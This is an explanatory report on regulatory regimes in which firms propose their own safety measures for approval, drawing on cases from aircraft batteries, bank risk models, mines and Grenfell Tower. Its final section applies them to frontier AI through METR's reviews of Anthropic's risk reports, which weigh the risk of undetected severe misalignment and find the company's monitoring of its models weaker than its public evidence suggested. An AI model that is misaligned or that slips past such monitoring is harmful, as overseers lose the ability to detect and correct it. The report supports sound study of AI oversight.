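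Factories in Bennear's study had to report their toxic releases every year, so managers and regulators could see whether a plan was working. An indicator like this can leave out some things that matter, but it has to get worse when safety does. A cladding manufacturer's number of certificates wouldn't qualify, because it could keep rising while the walls rotted.

Someone who can act on a problem also has to learn about it. In New Zealand the first signs appeared in the mid-1990s, but the panel did not begin work until 2002. North Carolina had already restricted similar cladding in 1996. The damage in New Zealand was inside walls, and owners who worried about home values and builders who worried about lawsuits had reasons to keep it hidden. Many settlements were also confidential, so a council might never have learned about leaking buildings that a neighboring council knew of. By contrast,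 half of the recalled AI devices in Ren and colleagues' study were recalled within 458 days of approval, and the FDA publishes recalls in a national database.

*Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* adds that New Zealand treated an uncertain danger as a known risk. If 2 in 100 ordinary roofs leak and each repair costs $10,000, an insurer can charge $200 a house and raise the price for a careless builder. Nobody had such figures for the new cladding, so people got no timely warning from insurance prices or lawsuits. The regulator would have had to look for problems itself, for example by opening up some of the first walls after two winters before letting builders use the cladding everywhere.

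This is harder for rare disasters. Offshore regulators can at least count small gas leaks, which happen much more often than explosions and can lead to them. Flammable cladding gives no such warning, and it can stay on a tower for years before a fire reveals the danger, as it did at Grenfell Tower in London.

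## Can regulators judge the proposals they receive?

An honest regulator can still approve a bad safety measure if its staff lack the skill or evidence to find the fault. It can also take years to assess a good one if it has too few reviewers. Limits on lobbying would solve neither problem.

### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a standard steel fire door jams once in every 10,000 closings. A manufacturer proposes a composite door instead and closes it 300 times without a jam. That is far too few closings to show that the new door jams as rarely as the old one.

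If a door has a probability p of failing each time it closes, and each closing is independent, the chance that it closes n times without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on p at the value where this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n. So 300 closings without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the composite door fails less than about 1% of the time, which could still be 100 times as often as the steel door. To show a rate below one in 10,000, the manufacturer would need about 30,000 such closings.

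A door exactly as good as steel fails once in 10,000 closings, so it has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 closings without a failure. A regulator that required 30,000 would therefore reject most such doors. If it required only 300, it would accept nearly all of them, but also 86% of doors that fail five times as often. More testing would reduce both kinds of mistake, but while it is cheap for doors, it is very expensive for aircraft.

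Safety engineers often test protections against rare events by causing the event on purpose. A fire door may go a century without being exposed to a fire, but a laboratory can test one in a furnace. The method works well if the laboratory knows how to recreate the danger, which is harder with a new technology.

### The Boeing 787's batteries

In 2004 Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries in its new 787. The existing rules did not adequately cover the ways these batteries can fail, so in 2007 the FAA issued nine "special conditions" intended to make them as safe as its standards required. Boeing proposed tests and analyses to show compliance, and the FAA approved the plan.

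On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a Boeing 787 parked at Boston's airport. Nine days later another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after a battery failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, describes what went wrong in *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014).

Boeing estimated that a battery cell would vent, releasing its contents under pressure, about once in 10 million flight hours. It happened twice before the fleet had flown 52,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two such failures in that time would have been less than 1 in 70,000.

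The estimate came from about 14,000 industrial cells made by GS Yuasa, the battery's manufacturer, none of which had failed. If all the cells had run continuously for two years, they would have provided about 30 million hours of experience for an eight-cell battery, enough to support a rate of one in 10 million under the 3/n bound. But the NTSB found no documented analysis of whether the industrial cells had worked under similar conditions. An aircraft battery goes through changes in altitude, for example, and may be charged and discharged differently, so even a long industrial record without failures may reveal little about how a cell will behave in a plane.

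Boeing also had to consider what would happen if one cell failed. In November 2006 GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through a cell to cause a short circuit. The cell released smoke, but its neighbours did not vent. Boeing concluded from this test and the industrial record that overheating would not spread from one cell to the next. One successful test is weak evidence, because a battery in which overheating spreads half the time would have a 50% chance of passing.

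The test was also too gentle. GS Yuasa used an early version of the battery, did not ground it as it would be on the aircraft, and did not heat it to its maximum operating temperature. When Japanese investigators later drove nails into three batteries, overheating spread in the two they had connected and grounded as on the aircraft, but not in the third, which they had left ungrounded.

Experience with older batteries may have misled the engineers as well. Boeing set the maximum operating temperature at 158°F (70°C), the same limit it used for the nickel-cadmium batteries in its other aircraft. Investigators found that the lithium-ion cells began to heat themselves at 144°F (62°C).

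FAA engineers and Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA reviewed the safety assessment but missed these weaknesses, partly because Boeing had not stated its assumption that overheating would not spread, or explained why that assumption should hold in all conditions. The documents also did not link each special condition to the relevant hazards, assumptions and tests, so a reviewer could easily overlook a missing test.

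One of the conditions required the design to prevent "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". According to the NTSB's safety recommendations of May 2014, representatives of both Boeing and the FAA testified that they had thought this condition applied only to failures that produced smoke and fire. The FAA had therefore written a strict condition and then accepted a narrow reading of it.

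Nobody on board was hurt in Boston, though a firefighter had minor injuries. The FAA grounded the American fleet until Boeing had added insulation between the cells, a steel enclosure and a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. The NTSB blamed Boeing for leaving the worst effects of a short circuit out of its design requirements, and the FAA for not noticing the omission.

### A backlog of chemical plants

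While the FAA had one battery design to examine, the Department of Homeland Security had to judge security plans from thousands of chemical plants. Under a programme the department set up in 2007 to protect the plants from terrorists, each high-risk plant chose its own measures to meet 18 performance standards on matters such as fences, entry controls and cybersecurity. Each plan needed the department's approval.

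More than four years later, the department had not approved any plans. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013), a report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examines the reasons. The department had given reviewers no guidance on how to judge a plan, so they treated the flexible standards as a checklist of prescriptive rules. Under an interim process, specialists read each plan one after another, and a single quality reviewer then had to check thousands of plans. The programme also had trouble hiring people with the right skills. These problems arose despite substantial funding. By the end of the 2012 financial year, the department had dedicated about $442 million to the programme and had authority for 242 full-time posts.

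In July 2012 the department began using teams of specialists who read different parts of a plan at the same time. It approved 18 plans by December and expected to approve 30 to 40 a month from then on. About 3,120 plans were still waiting for a review to begin, so GAO estimated the work would take another seven to nine years. The estimate did not include about 900 plants that the department had not yet assigned a final risk level.

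The pace then improved much more than this forecast implied, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015).

| Date | Plans approved | Approvals a month | Estimated time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | None | None | No estimate |
| December 2012 | 18 | 30 to 40 expected | 7 to 9 years |
| April 2015 | 1,727 | 80 to 100 | 9 to 12 months |

Officials credited better guidance, a new case management system and a larger role for inspectors, who helped plants correct their plans during visits, with reducing the backlog. The department could also reuse documents about security procedures that were the same across a company's plants. But some of the backlog disappeared because about 600 plants left the programme's high-risk list.

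Faster approval did not ensure that plants carried out their plans. Of the first 69 plants with completed inspection reports, 34 had missed deadlines for at least one measure in their approved plans. The department could fine plants up to $25,000 a day, but it had not ordered any of these plants to comply. Instead, it gave them between three weeks and a year of extra time.

Some of the information behind the programme was also wrong. Plants reported how far a cloud of toxic gas could travel and still cause serious injury, and the department used this distance to decide which plants were high-risk. GAO estimated that 44% of plants with such a danger had misreported the distance. One plant reported 0.9 miles when the correct figure was 2.4. The department did not verify the figures from plants that it left off the high-risk list for toxic releases, so a plant that understated its distance by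 mistake might never have to submit a plan.

### When everyone asks for an exception

A regulator can reduce its workload by setting a default rule and reviewing only the firms that want something different. This fails if the rule suits hardly any firms, as the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) found with pipelines.

After hackers disrupted the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, TSA issued two cybersecurity directives. The July directive required specific measures but let operators propose alternatives. In a joint letter that August, trade associations including GPA Midstream (2021) complained that the measures could conflict with existing safety rules and that the timetable was unsafe.

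Some of the prescribed measures were designed for office computers. For example, TSA required multifactor authentication, in which a user proves their identity in a second way, such as with a code from a phone. This is much harder to add to an industrial controller than to an email account.

TSA received more than 380 requests for alternative measures in about a year, according to SC Media's *Revisions to TSA pipeline cyber rules highlight delicate balance between fed goals*. The directive covered about 100 operators, so they averaged nearly four requests each. TSA had increased its pipeline cybersecurity staff from five in 2019 to more than 20, and it created a "surge team" of cybersecurity experts, policy writers and lawyers to help them.

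In 2021, TSA's head told senators that the agency reviewed requests for exceptions "relatively quickly", Cybersecurity Dive reported. But by May 2022, requests were overwhelming its cybersecurity team, according to a Politico report cited by SecurityWeek. TSA closed 41 of them by changing the directive to allow 15 days instead of 7 for certain actions. When dozens of firms ask for the same exception, the regulator can learn that its rule is wrong and correct it for everyone.

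In July 2022 TSA replaced most of the prescribed measures with required outcomes (TSA, 2022). Each operator had to propose its own plan for achieving them and get TSA's approval. This moved the agency from alternative compliance to plan approval, and it would review about 100 complete plans instead of hundreds of separate requests.

TSA estimated in its *Pipeline Corporate Security Review (PCSR)* that a team of five would need two weeks to write a plan, at a total cost of about $3.3 million for all 100 operators. It expected approved plans to make inspections easier by giving operators and inspectors the same standard to work from. A January 2026 notice summarised by PolicyRisk (2026) still requires critical pipeline companies to have their plans approved.

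Approving plans was probably more manageable for TSA than for the chemical security programme because TSA had fewer operators to deal with. But its reviewers still needed to know how pipelines work to judge the plans. Padraic O'Reilly, whose company sells cybersecurity services to the energy industry, told SC Media that TSA needed more help from agencies with experience of industrial equipment.

### Judging the company instead of its products

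A regulator with too many products to review might review the companies that make them instead. The FDA tried this with medical software from 2017 to 2022. A software maker may update its product many times a year, and the FDA hoped to give companies with a record of careful work a quicker review, or no review for some low-risk products.

Nine companies took part in the pilot. FDA staff examined how they developed and tested software, fixed defects, handled complaints and dealt with security problems, and identified 250 possible measures of performance. They also compared ordinary reviews with reviews of mock applications, in which an appraisal of the company replaced some of the usual documents. The pilot did not affect whether a product reached the market.

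FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains why the agency concluded that the approach was "not practical to implement" under existing law:

- The FDA limited the pilot to nine companies because collecting the same information from ten or more would have required separate government approval.
- It could formally use the new approach only for new types of device on the De Novo route, so it had few products to study.
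- Any special controls it created for a participant's device would also have bound companies outside the pilot.
- It could not require participants to supply extra information. They volunteered a lot, but in forms that were hard to compare.

Congress could remove all these obstacles. Steve Silverman, a former head of device compliance at the FDA, wants Congress to support another attempt (Silverman, in *Digital Health Precertification*).

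A new law would not solve every problem, though. The FDA found that appraising a company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these reviews were especially valuable for new or higher-risk ones. For example, a company may fix every reported defect in its stroke-detection program within a day, but the program may still miss strokes in brain scans from a machine it has not been used with before. Appraising the company is most useful for questions with the same answer for all its products, such as how it tracks changes to its code.

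Reviewers could use an appraisal that simply stated a company had passed, or one that gave a detailed report, but short summaries left them with more questions than answers. The FDA had also begun the appraisals without fixed criteria, to avoid settling on a design too early, and the results were too vague to support decisions about real products.

### Templates, fees and outside help

Congress tried to speed up chemical plant approvals with a template. From June 2015, plants in the two lower tiers of the high-risk list could get a faster decision by adopting a set of measures the department had already specified, such as a fence of a certain height. By April 2017, only 2 of 2,496 eligible plants had used the template, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2017).

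The two plants liked the template because it showed them exactly what to do and saved them time and money. But most others had submitted ordinary plans before it became available. Some may also have found the measures too strict, or wanted the inspector's visit that came with an ordinary review. A template published in 2007 might have been much more popular, but the department would have had to specify good measures before seeing any plans.

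Fees can pay for more reviewers. American drug companies have paid the FDA fees since 1992, under a system that also sets target dates for its decisions. Approvals have become much faster. But Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a target date were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. If Carpenter and his colleagues were right, a regulator that accepts fees should be careful about promising decisions by a fixed date in exchange for them.

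Outside reviewers can supply skills as well as time. The chemical security programme used contractors for technical reviews but kept the decisions for its own staff. The FDA suggested that accredited third parties might help to appraise software companies. The NTSB recommended that a panel of independent experts advise the FAA on new aircraft technology from early in certification. In August 2014 the FAA replied that it was arranging internal meetings on how to do this. An expert on lithium-ion batteries might well have questioned the nail test in 2006, when Boeing could still have changed the design cheaply. Outside evaluators have begun to play a similar role in AI by reviewing companies' risk reports.

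Regulators can also approve a proposal in stages. The chemical security programme began to authorise plans with conditions, so that inspectors could visit a plant before its plan was complete. This sped up approvals, partly by postponing the difficult question of how plants would check their staff against the department's database of suspected terrorists. The department had still not settled that question as of May 2015.

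Regulators can also stage approval by limiting how widely a firm can use a new measure at first, which reduces the harm from a mistake. But the limited stage may be too short to reveal a rare fault. The 787's batteries failed about once every 26,000 flight hours, though that estimate rests on only two failures. At that rate, a trial without passengers would have needed about 78,000 flight hours for a 95% chance of at least one failure. Ten aircraft each flying 12 hours a day would have taken nearly two years to reach that total.

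## Do firms bend the approval process in their favour?

Boeing's battery tests were weak, and the FAA's reviewers missed it. A firm can also deliberately make weak evidence look strong, or get officials to ask fewer questions. When a regulator approves something dangerous, the cause may be capture, lack of skill or deceit, and these can be hard to tell apart from outside. Banking offers the best statistics, because banks predict how many borrowers will default and researchers can later count how many did.

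### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agrees on international minimums. Its second set of standards, Basel II, took effect in Germany in 2007. Under the standard approach, a bank normally holds €8 of capital for every €100 it lends without security to a company with no credit rating. A bank can instead use its own models to estimate how likely each borrower is to default within a year, and an official formula converts the estimate into a capital requirement.

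Supervisors had to approve the models first. A German bank submitted a plan for moving its loans to the new approach, one portfolio at a time. For each portfolio, it had to show that it had used the models internally for at least three years and that they measured risk well. Supervisors held back portfolios whose models they found unsatisfactory. After approval, the bank had to check its estimates against actual defaults every year. This was a form of alternative compliance, although regulators set the formula to require slightly less capital on average, to compensate banks for the cost of building the models.

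A bank can save money by estimating a lower chance that its borrowers will default, because it can then hold less capital. If it estimates a borrower's chance of default at 0.38%, the formula requires about €5.19 of capital per €100 of loans. If the true chance is 0.54%, the bank should hold €6.09. On €10 billion of such loans, the lower estimate reduces the required capital by €90 million.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, tested whether German banks took advantage of a new approach that used their own estimates of default risk to help set how much capital they had to hold. Approval took years, so the same bank would have some portfolios under the new approach and others still waiting. It estimated default risk for both, but only the estimates in approved portfolios affected its capital requirement. Two banks could therefore be lending to the same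 company in the same year, with only one bank's estimate affecting how much capital it had to hold.

Behn and colleagues followed the larger corporate loans of 1,603 banks, 45 of which had applied to use models, from 2008 to 2012. The estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29% lower. The researchers also divided about 238,000 loans under approved models into four equal groups and compared the banks' estimates with actual defaults.

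| Bank's estimate of the chance of default | Actual default rate compared with the estimate | Capital required per €100 of unsecured lending | Capital required at the actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times as high | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times as high | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times as high | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times as high | €13.50 | €14.30 |

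The estimates were furthest off for the supposedly safest borrowers, where the formula is steepest and a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, an increase of 76% over what they held against the unsecured part of these loans.

Honest mistakes could explain some of this. When several banks assess the same company, the one with the lowest estimate of the risk may offer the best terms and win the loan, so banks tend to end up with loans whose risk they have underestimated. But the banks charged higher interest on loans under approved models than on other loans, even to the same company, which suggests that they knew about the risk. They also reported lower risk estimates when they were short of capital.

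### The same pattern in other countries

American data allow a more direct comparison, because several banks often share one large loan. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compares what those banks told regulators about the same borrower at the same time. The 2014 version covers 15 banks and nearly 15,000 loans between 2010 and 2013. One bank's default estimates averaged 25% below the median for the same loans, while another's averaged 69% above it.

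Banks with less capital reported lower risk. Across whole loan portfolios, banks with little capital estimated the chance of default at up to about one percentage point lower than banks with plenty, a gap that could change the capital required for a typical loan by a third. Plosser and Santos point out that an incompetent bank would make errors in both directions, so lack of skill does not explain estimates that are consistently too low. The bias was stronger for private companies, about which outsiders know less. But the study compares banks' estimates with one another, not with actual defaults, so it cannot show how far the typical bank was from the truth. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their required capital.

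Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, examined trading instead of lending. Large banks report a daily loss that they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. In a quarter with 63 trading days, a bank that reports accurately would exceed that figure 0.63 times on average. Across 497 quarterly reports by American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013, the average was 0.54, which looks consistent with accurate reporting. But after a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it exceeded its reported figure an average of 1.17 more times in the next quarter.

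Regulators punished banks that breached their limits too often. A bank normally had to hold capital equal to three times its reported ten-day risk, and the multiplier rose in steps from three to four as its breaches in a year went from four to ten. Suppose the true risk is $100 million, so an honest bank holds $300 million. A bank that reports $75 million holds only $225 million. If regulators catch it and apply the maximum multiplier, it has to hold $300 million, the same as the honest bank. It also faces closer scrutiny, but it held less capital until it was caught.

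Banks that had just passed the threshold for a penalty had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues think this is because a bank that has already incurred most of the penalty for getting caught has less to lose by under-reporting again. Banks on either side of the threshold are unlikely to have differed enough in skill to explain the gap.

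A bank can lower the trading risk it reports, without falsifying anything, by changing how it calculates that risk. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported risk depended on the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data a bank used, and that banks with little capital tended to choose less conservative methods.

### What the supervisors could have known

The banking studies are strong evidence that firms skew their estimates in their own favour when regulators rely on them, but much weaker evidence of regulatory capture. Behn and colleagues consider capture as an explanation because large banks gained most from the new rules. Only the largest banks could afford to build the models, and they increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that stayed with the standard approach. But this could have happened without any official favouring them.

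Supervisors also had trouble seeing the problem. They had to check hundreds of models one at a time, with too few defaults in each to prove that the estimates were biased, and they did not see the interest rates. The underestimates were mostly in new loans. Banks did not suddenly lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new approach, which supervisors would have noticed easily.

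A regulator might reduce the bias by supplying the models itself. Behn and colleagues doubt that this would solve the problem, because banks could still seek out borrowers whose risk the official model understated. In their data, the mismatch between required capital and actual losses was larger where banks could estimate more of the inputs themselves.

### A limit on what the models can save

The Basel Committee later responded by keeping the models but limiting how far they could lower a bank's requirement. Under the output floor, agreed in 2017, a bank's total requirement cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. A bank that made only unsecured loans to unrated companies would have to hold at least €5.80 per €100 lent. The bank that estimated a 0.38% chance of default would therefore hold €5.80 instead of €5.19, close to the €5.85 to €6.09 that less biased estimates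 would require.

The output floor limits the damage from biased models that the supervisor misses. But a bank well above the floor can still save capital by understating its risks, and a bank at the floor saves none by lending to even safer companies. *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*, a Risk.net article, reports the Basel Committee's estimate that the floor would determine the capital requirements of almost a quarter of banks by 2028.

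Countries have been slow to adopt the Basel III reforms. By March 2026, about 75% of the jurisdictions represented on the Committee's oversight body had implemented the outstanding parts or were about to, according to MLex's *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation* (2026). The European Union began in January 2025 but chose a longer transition for the floor (Mondaq). Britain will start in January 2027, two years later than it first planned (Eurofi, 2026), and the floor will apply there in full from January 2030, according to KPMG.

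American law has had a stricter floor since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which makes large banks that use models hold at least as much capital as the generally applicable rules require. American regulators have not yet adopted their version of the latest Basel standards. Schroeder (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year.

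### The Crandall Canyon mine

Each American coal mine operator writes a plan for keeping the roof up, suited to its own mine, and the district manager of the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) has to approve it. At Crandall Canyon in Utah, the operator, Genwal Resources, proposed to remove coal from the thick barriers that earlier miners had left to support the main tunnels. Miners would cut the barriers into pillars, then remove the pillars as they retreated and let the roof fall behind them.

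In March 2007, the weight of the rock above made coal burst from the pillars on the north side of the mine, and Genwal stopped work there. It then proposed to mine the south side the same way, but with larger pillars. MSHA approved the plan in June. On 6 August the pillars collapsed and killed six miners. Ten days later another burst killed three rescuers, one of them an MSHA inspector.

MSHA's accident investigation found that Genwal's engineering consultant had used a computer model wrongly and overestimated the strength of the pillars. That analysis went into the approved plan. Genwal had also not properly reported earlier bursts, which were warning signs, and it had mined coal that the plan required it to leave in place. In 2012 the company pleaded guilty to two criminal misdemeanours.

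The Labor Department's inspector general audited the Mine Safety and Health Administration's (MSHA) approval of the mine operator's plan and reported in March 2008 that MSHA could not show it had made the right decision. The MSHA district had no explicit criteria for judging such plans and kept little record of how it had judged this one. The inspector general therefore concluded that MSHA also could not show that the process had been free from undue influence by the operator.

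Thin files don't prove capture, because a district office that was merely careless could have left the same files as one that gave in to a powerful company. If MSHA had recorded its reviewers' calculations and objections, and who overruled them, investigators could probably have told the difference. Many building codes require officials to give written reasons only when they refuse a proposal, but in a case like this the reasons for approving it matter more.

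### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has long authorised employees of aircraft makers to check compliance on its behalf. A Boeing engineer with this authority could approve Boeing's own analysis while Boeing paid the engineer's salary. Fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 people in Boeing's certification organisation. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX.

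The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push its nose down automatically. Boeing designed it for rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail much further. A single sensor, which measured the wing's angle to the air, could trigger it. When that sensor failed, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

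The inspector general found that Boeing had not sent certification documents describing the change to the FAA. FAA test pilots knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements did not. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those training officials about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the pilots the following year. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to the system, since airlines would pay less for a plane that required simulator training.

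Some evidence points towards regulatory capture. The House transportation committee's majority staff reported in 2020 that, after Boeing objected, FAA managers had overruled their own experts on safety questions, including the protection of the 737 MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. The committee also published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees authorised to act for the FAA had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

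A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary took a more favourable view, concluding in January 2020 that delegation was an effective part of the system and that treating the 737 MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer. Delegation does work for a great many routine findings, but it was a poor way to review MCAS because the officials who might have questioned the design did not know what it could do. Later in 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act on its behalf and added protections against interference with those employees.

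### Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower in London spread up the outside of the building through its new cladding and killed 72 people. In its final report, published in September 2024, the public inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" by the companies that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation.

England's rules required the outside of a tall building to resist the spread of fire. The official guidance recommended insulation that hardly burns, but it also accepted a wall that had passed a large-scale fire test. Celotex, which made most of Grenfell Tower's insulation, chose the fire test in 2014. After its first test wall failed, Celotex added fire-resisting boards at critical points in the next one. That wall passed, and the published report didn't mention the boards. The Grenfell inquiry found that staff at the Building Research Establishment, the laboratory that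 ran the test, had been complicit. A pass also applied only to the whole wall as tested, but Celotex marketed the insulation as suitable for tall buildings in general.

Arconic, which made the cladding panels, had test results from 2005 showing that the panels burned much more fiercely when folded into boxes than when riveted flat. The inquiry found that Arconic concealed this from the British Board of Agrément, a private certifier, which issued a certificate covering both forms. The builders at Grenfell used the folded form. Arconic's French subsidiary denied misleading anyone.

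This was primarily deceit, and worse than reporting only the best of several tests. But the certifiers could have asked harder questions. The inquiry criticised the Board and Local Authority Building Control, a body representing council inspectors, for accommodating the manufacturers who were their customers. Local officials then relied on the certificates, as they had with New Zealand's leaky cladding. Nobody had to bribe or persuade those officials, because the certifiers had already made the weak decision.

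The government's part is harder to classify. In 2001 it received the results of a test in which similar panels burned violently, but it kept the results confidential and did not tighten its guidance. A coroner called for clearer guidance in 2013, after an earlier London tower block fire, and the government had still not revised it by 2017. The inquiry blamed poor management and a drive to reduce regulation that led officials to ignore or delay matters of life and death. These failures helped the industry, but they count as capture under the narrower definition only if the industry brought them about.

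The inquiry recommended that certificates include all the test results they are based on, and that manufacturers disclose a product's full test history. It also recommended a single construction regulator that would certify products itself. The government agreed to a single regulator but argued that the regulator should not issue certificates, because it would then be overseeing its own work.

### Are ordinary rules any better protected?

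These cases would count against approval regimes only if regulators who write general rules do better. In the best-known study of business influence on rules, published in 2006, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 American federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 public comments on them. They compared what commenters wanted with how the agency changed each proposed rule. Agencies moved towards what businesses asked for, but comments from other groups had no clear effect. Business influence also grew with the share of comments that came from businesses.

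The study of public comments covered fairly obscure rules from a few labour and transport agencies, so its result may not apply to rules that newspapers cover. An agency may also change a proposal because a company has pointed out a real mistake. But companies probably also have influence that doesn't show up in public comments. In 2011 Wendy Wagner and two colleagues studied 90 air pollution standards and found that, before the EPA published its proposals, industry had about 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency as public interest groups did.

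The wider research is mixed. Tran and colleagues note that early studies found little sign of disproportionate business influence, but later studies with more data did find it. They also describe a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where agencies referred to comments, they did not change the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups while rejecting them, perhaps to protect the rule in court.

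Banks have fought general rules as well as adjusting their own models in their favour. In July 2023 American regulators proposed a version of the Basel reforms that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16%. The banks campaigned against it, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve announced changes that would have cut the increase to about 9% for the largest of them. Regulators never finalised that version and issued a new one in March 2026. According to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*, the background was a perception that American rules had become too complex and stricter than the international standard. The banks' objections may have been partly right, but the episode is little evidence that general rules are harder to influence by lobbying than model approvals.

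No study appears to have directly compared how much firms influence a regulator's approvals with how much they influence its general rules on the same risk. Researchers would need a field where some regulators approve firms' proposals and others write the safety measures themselves, and a way to assess safety that doesn't depend on the firms' own reports. Buhl and colleagues' suggestion that rulemaking may be easier for firms to influence is therefore untested.

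The German loans come closest, because the banks' models can at least be compared with the rule they replaced. That rule, the standard approach, required about €8 of capital per €100 of unsecured lending to almost every company, however risky. For the supposedly safest quarter of loans, actual defaults implied that banks needed €6.10. The standard rule was therefore somewhat too strict, while the approved models, which required only €1.90, were far too lenient. For the riskiest quarter, actual defaults implied that banks needed €14.30. The models required €13.50, which was nearly right, while the standard rule would have left the banks with little more than half the capital they needed.

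## Do these records apply to frontier AI?

Borrowers eventually repay or default, so researchers could show that German banks had understated their risks. Nobody can similarly check a developer's claim that its model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The closest thing to a live test of this approach is a series of reviews in 2026 in which METR, a nonprofit evaluator, judged the case Anthropic had made for its own models. METR had no power to reject anything, but it assessed the kind of argument a regulator would have to evaluate.

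### A risk that nobody can count

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) agreed in May, but found the evidence inadequate to establish that conclusion. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff because the models already passed most of its tests of how well they worked on their own. One person left a question blank, and Anthropic counted that as a no.

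METR had good reason to distrust a survey. In an experiment it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own tests had found limits to what the model could do, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field.

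Anthropic's second report, published in August, is 186 pages long and raised the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) supports that rating with eight main claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects all its behaviour and that Anthropic has not noticed. Two reviewers could both accept this claim but disagree a hundredfold about the risk if one took "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 10,000.

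Some safeguards are much easier to measure than others. A reviewer can attack a filter thousands of times and count how often it fails, so the record of medical devices is a reasonable guide to how approving filters would work. New Zealand's building code, under which officials had to decide how much dampness was "undue", is a closer parallel for claims about what a model would do in untested circumstances.

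### What METR saw in October and November

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

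An official with the power to approve or refuse would have found this awkward. Because a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, the official could have refused approval while believing the models were safe. An official who approved it would have needed to set an early expiry date, because the next model might be more capable.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Because of these examples, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A competitor or critic with only the public version would therefore have overestimated the monitoring, and a competitor might have copied it.

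By November METR had far more access, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on extensive internal data. It estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the August report had understated this speed-up. METR still agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

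This shows that a reviewer with access to internal data can correct a developer's account on a point that matters for safety. It does not prove that Anthropic shaded its figures as the banks did. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what it showed overall.

Other people cannot check METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. A building official approving a new door doesn't face this conflict, because publishing the door's furnace test results doesn't help anyone build something more dangerous.

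Timing was also a problem. METR published its November review 113 days after the date of the models it covered. If models were improving twice as fast as before, they would have made the equivalent of more than seven months' progress at the old pace while the developer wrote its report and METR reviewed it. Timber, by contrast, did not change during the nearly five years American building officials needed to write tall timber buildings into their code.

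### When a model suspects a test

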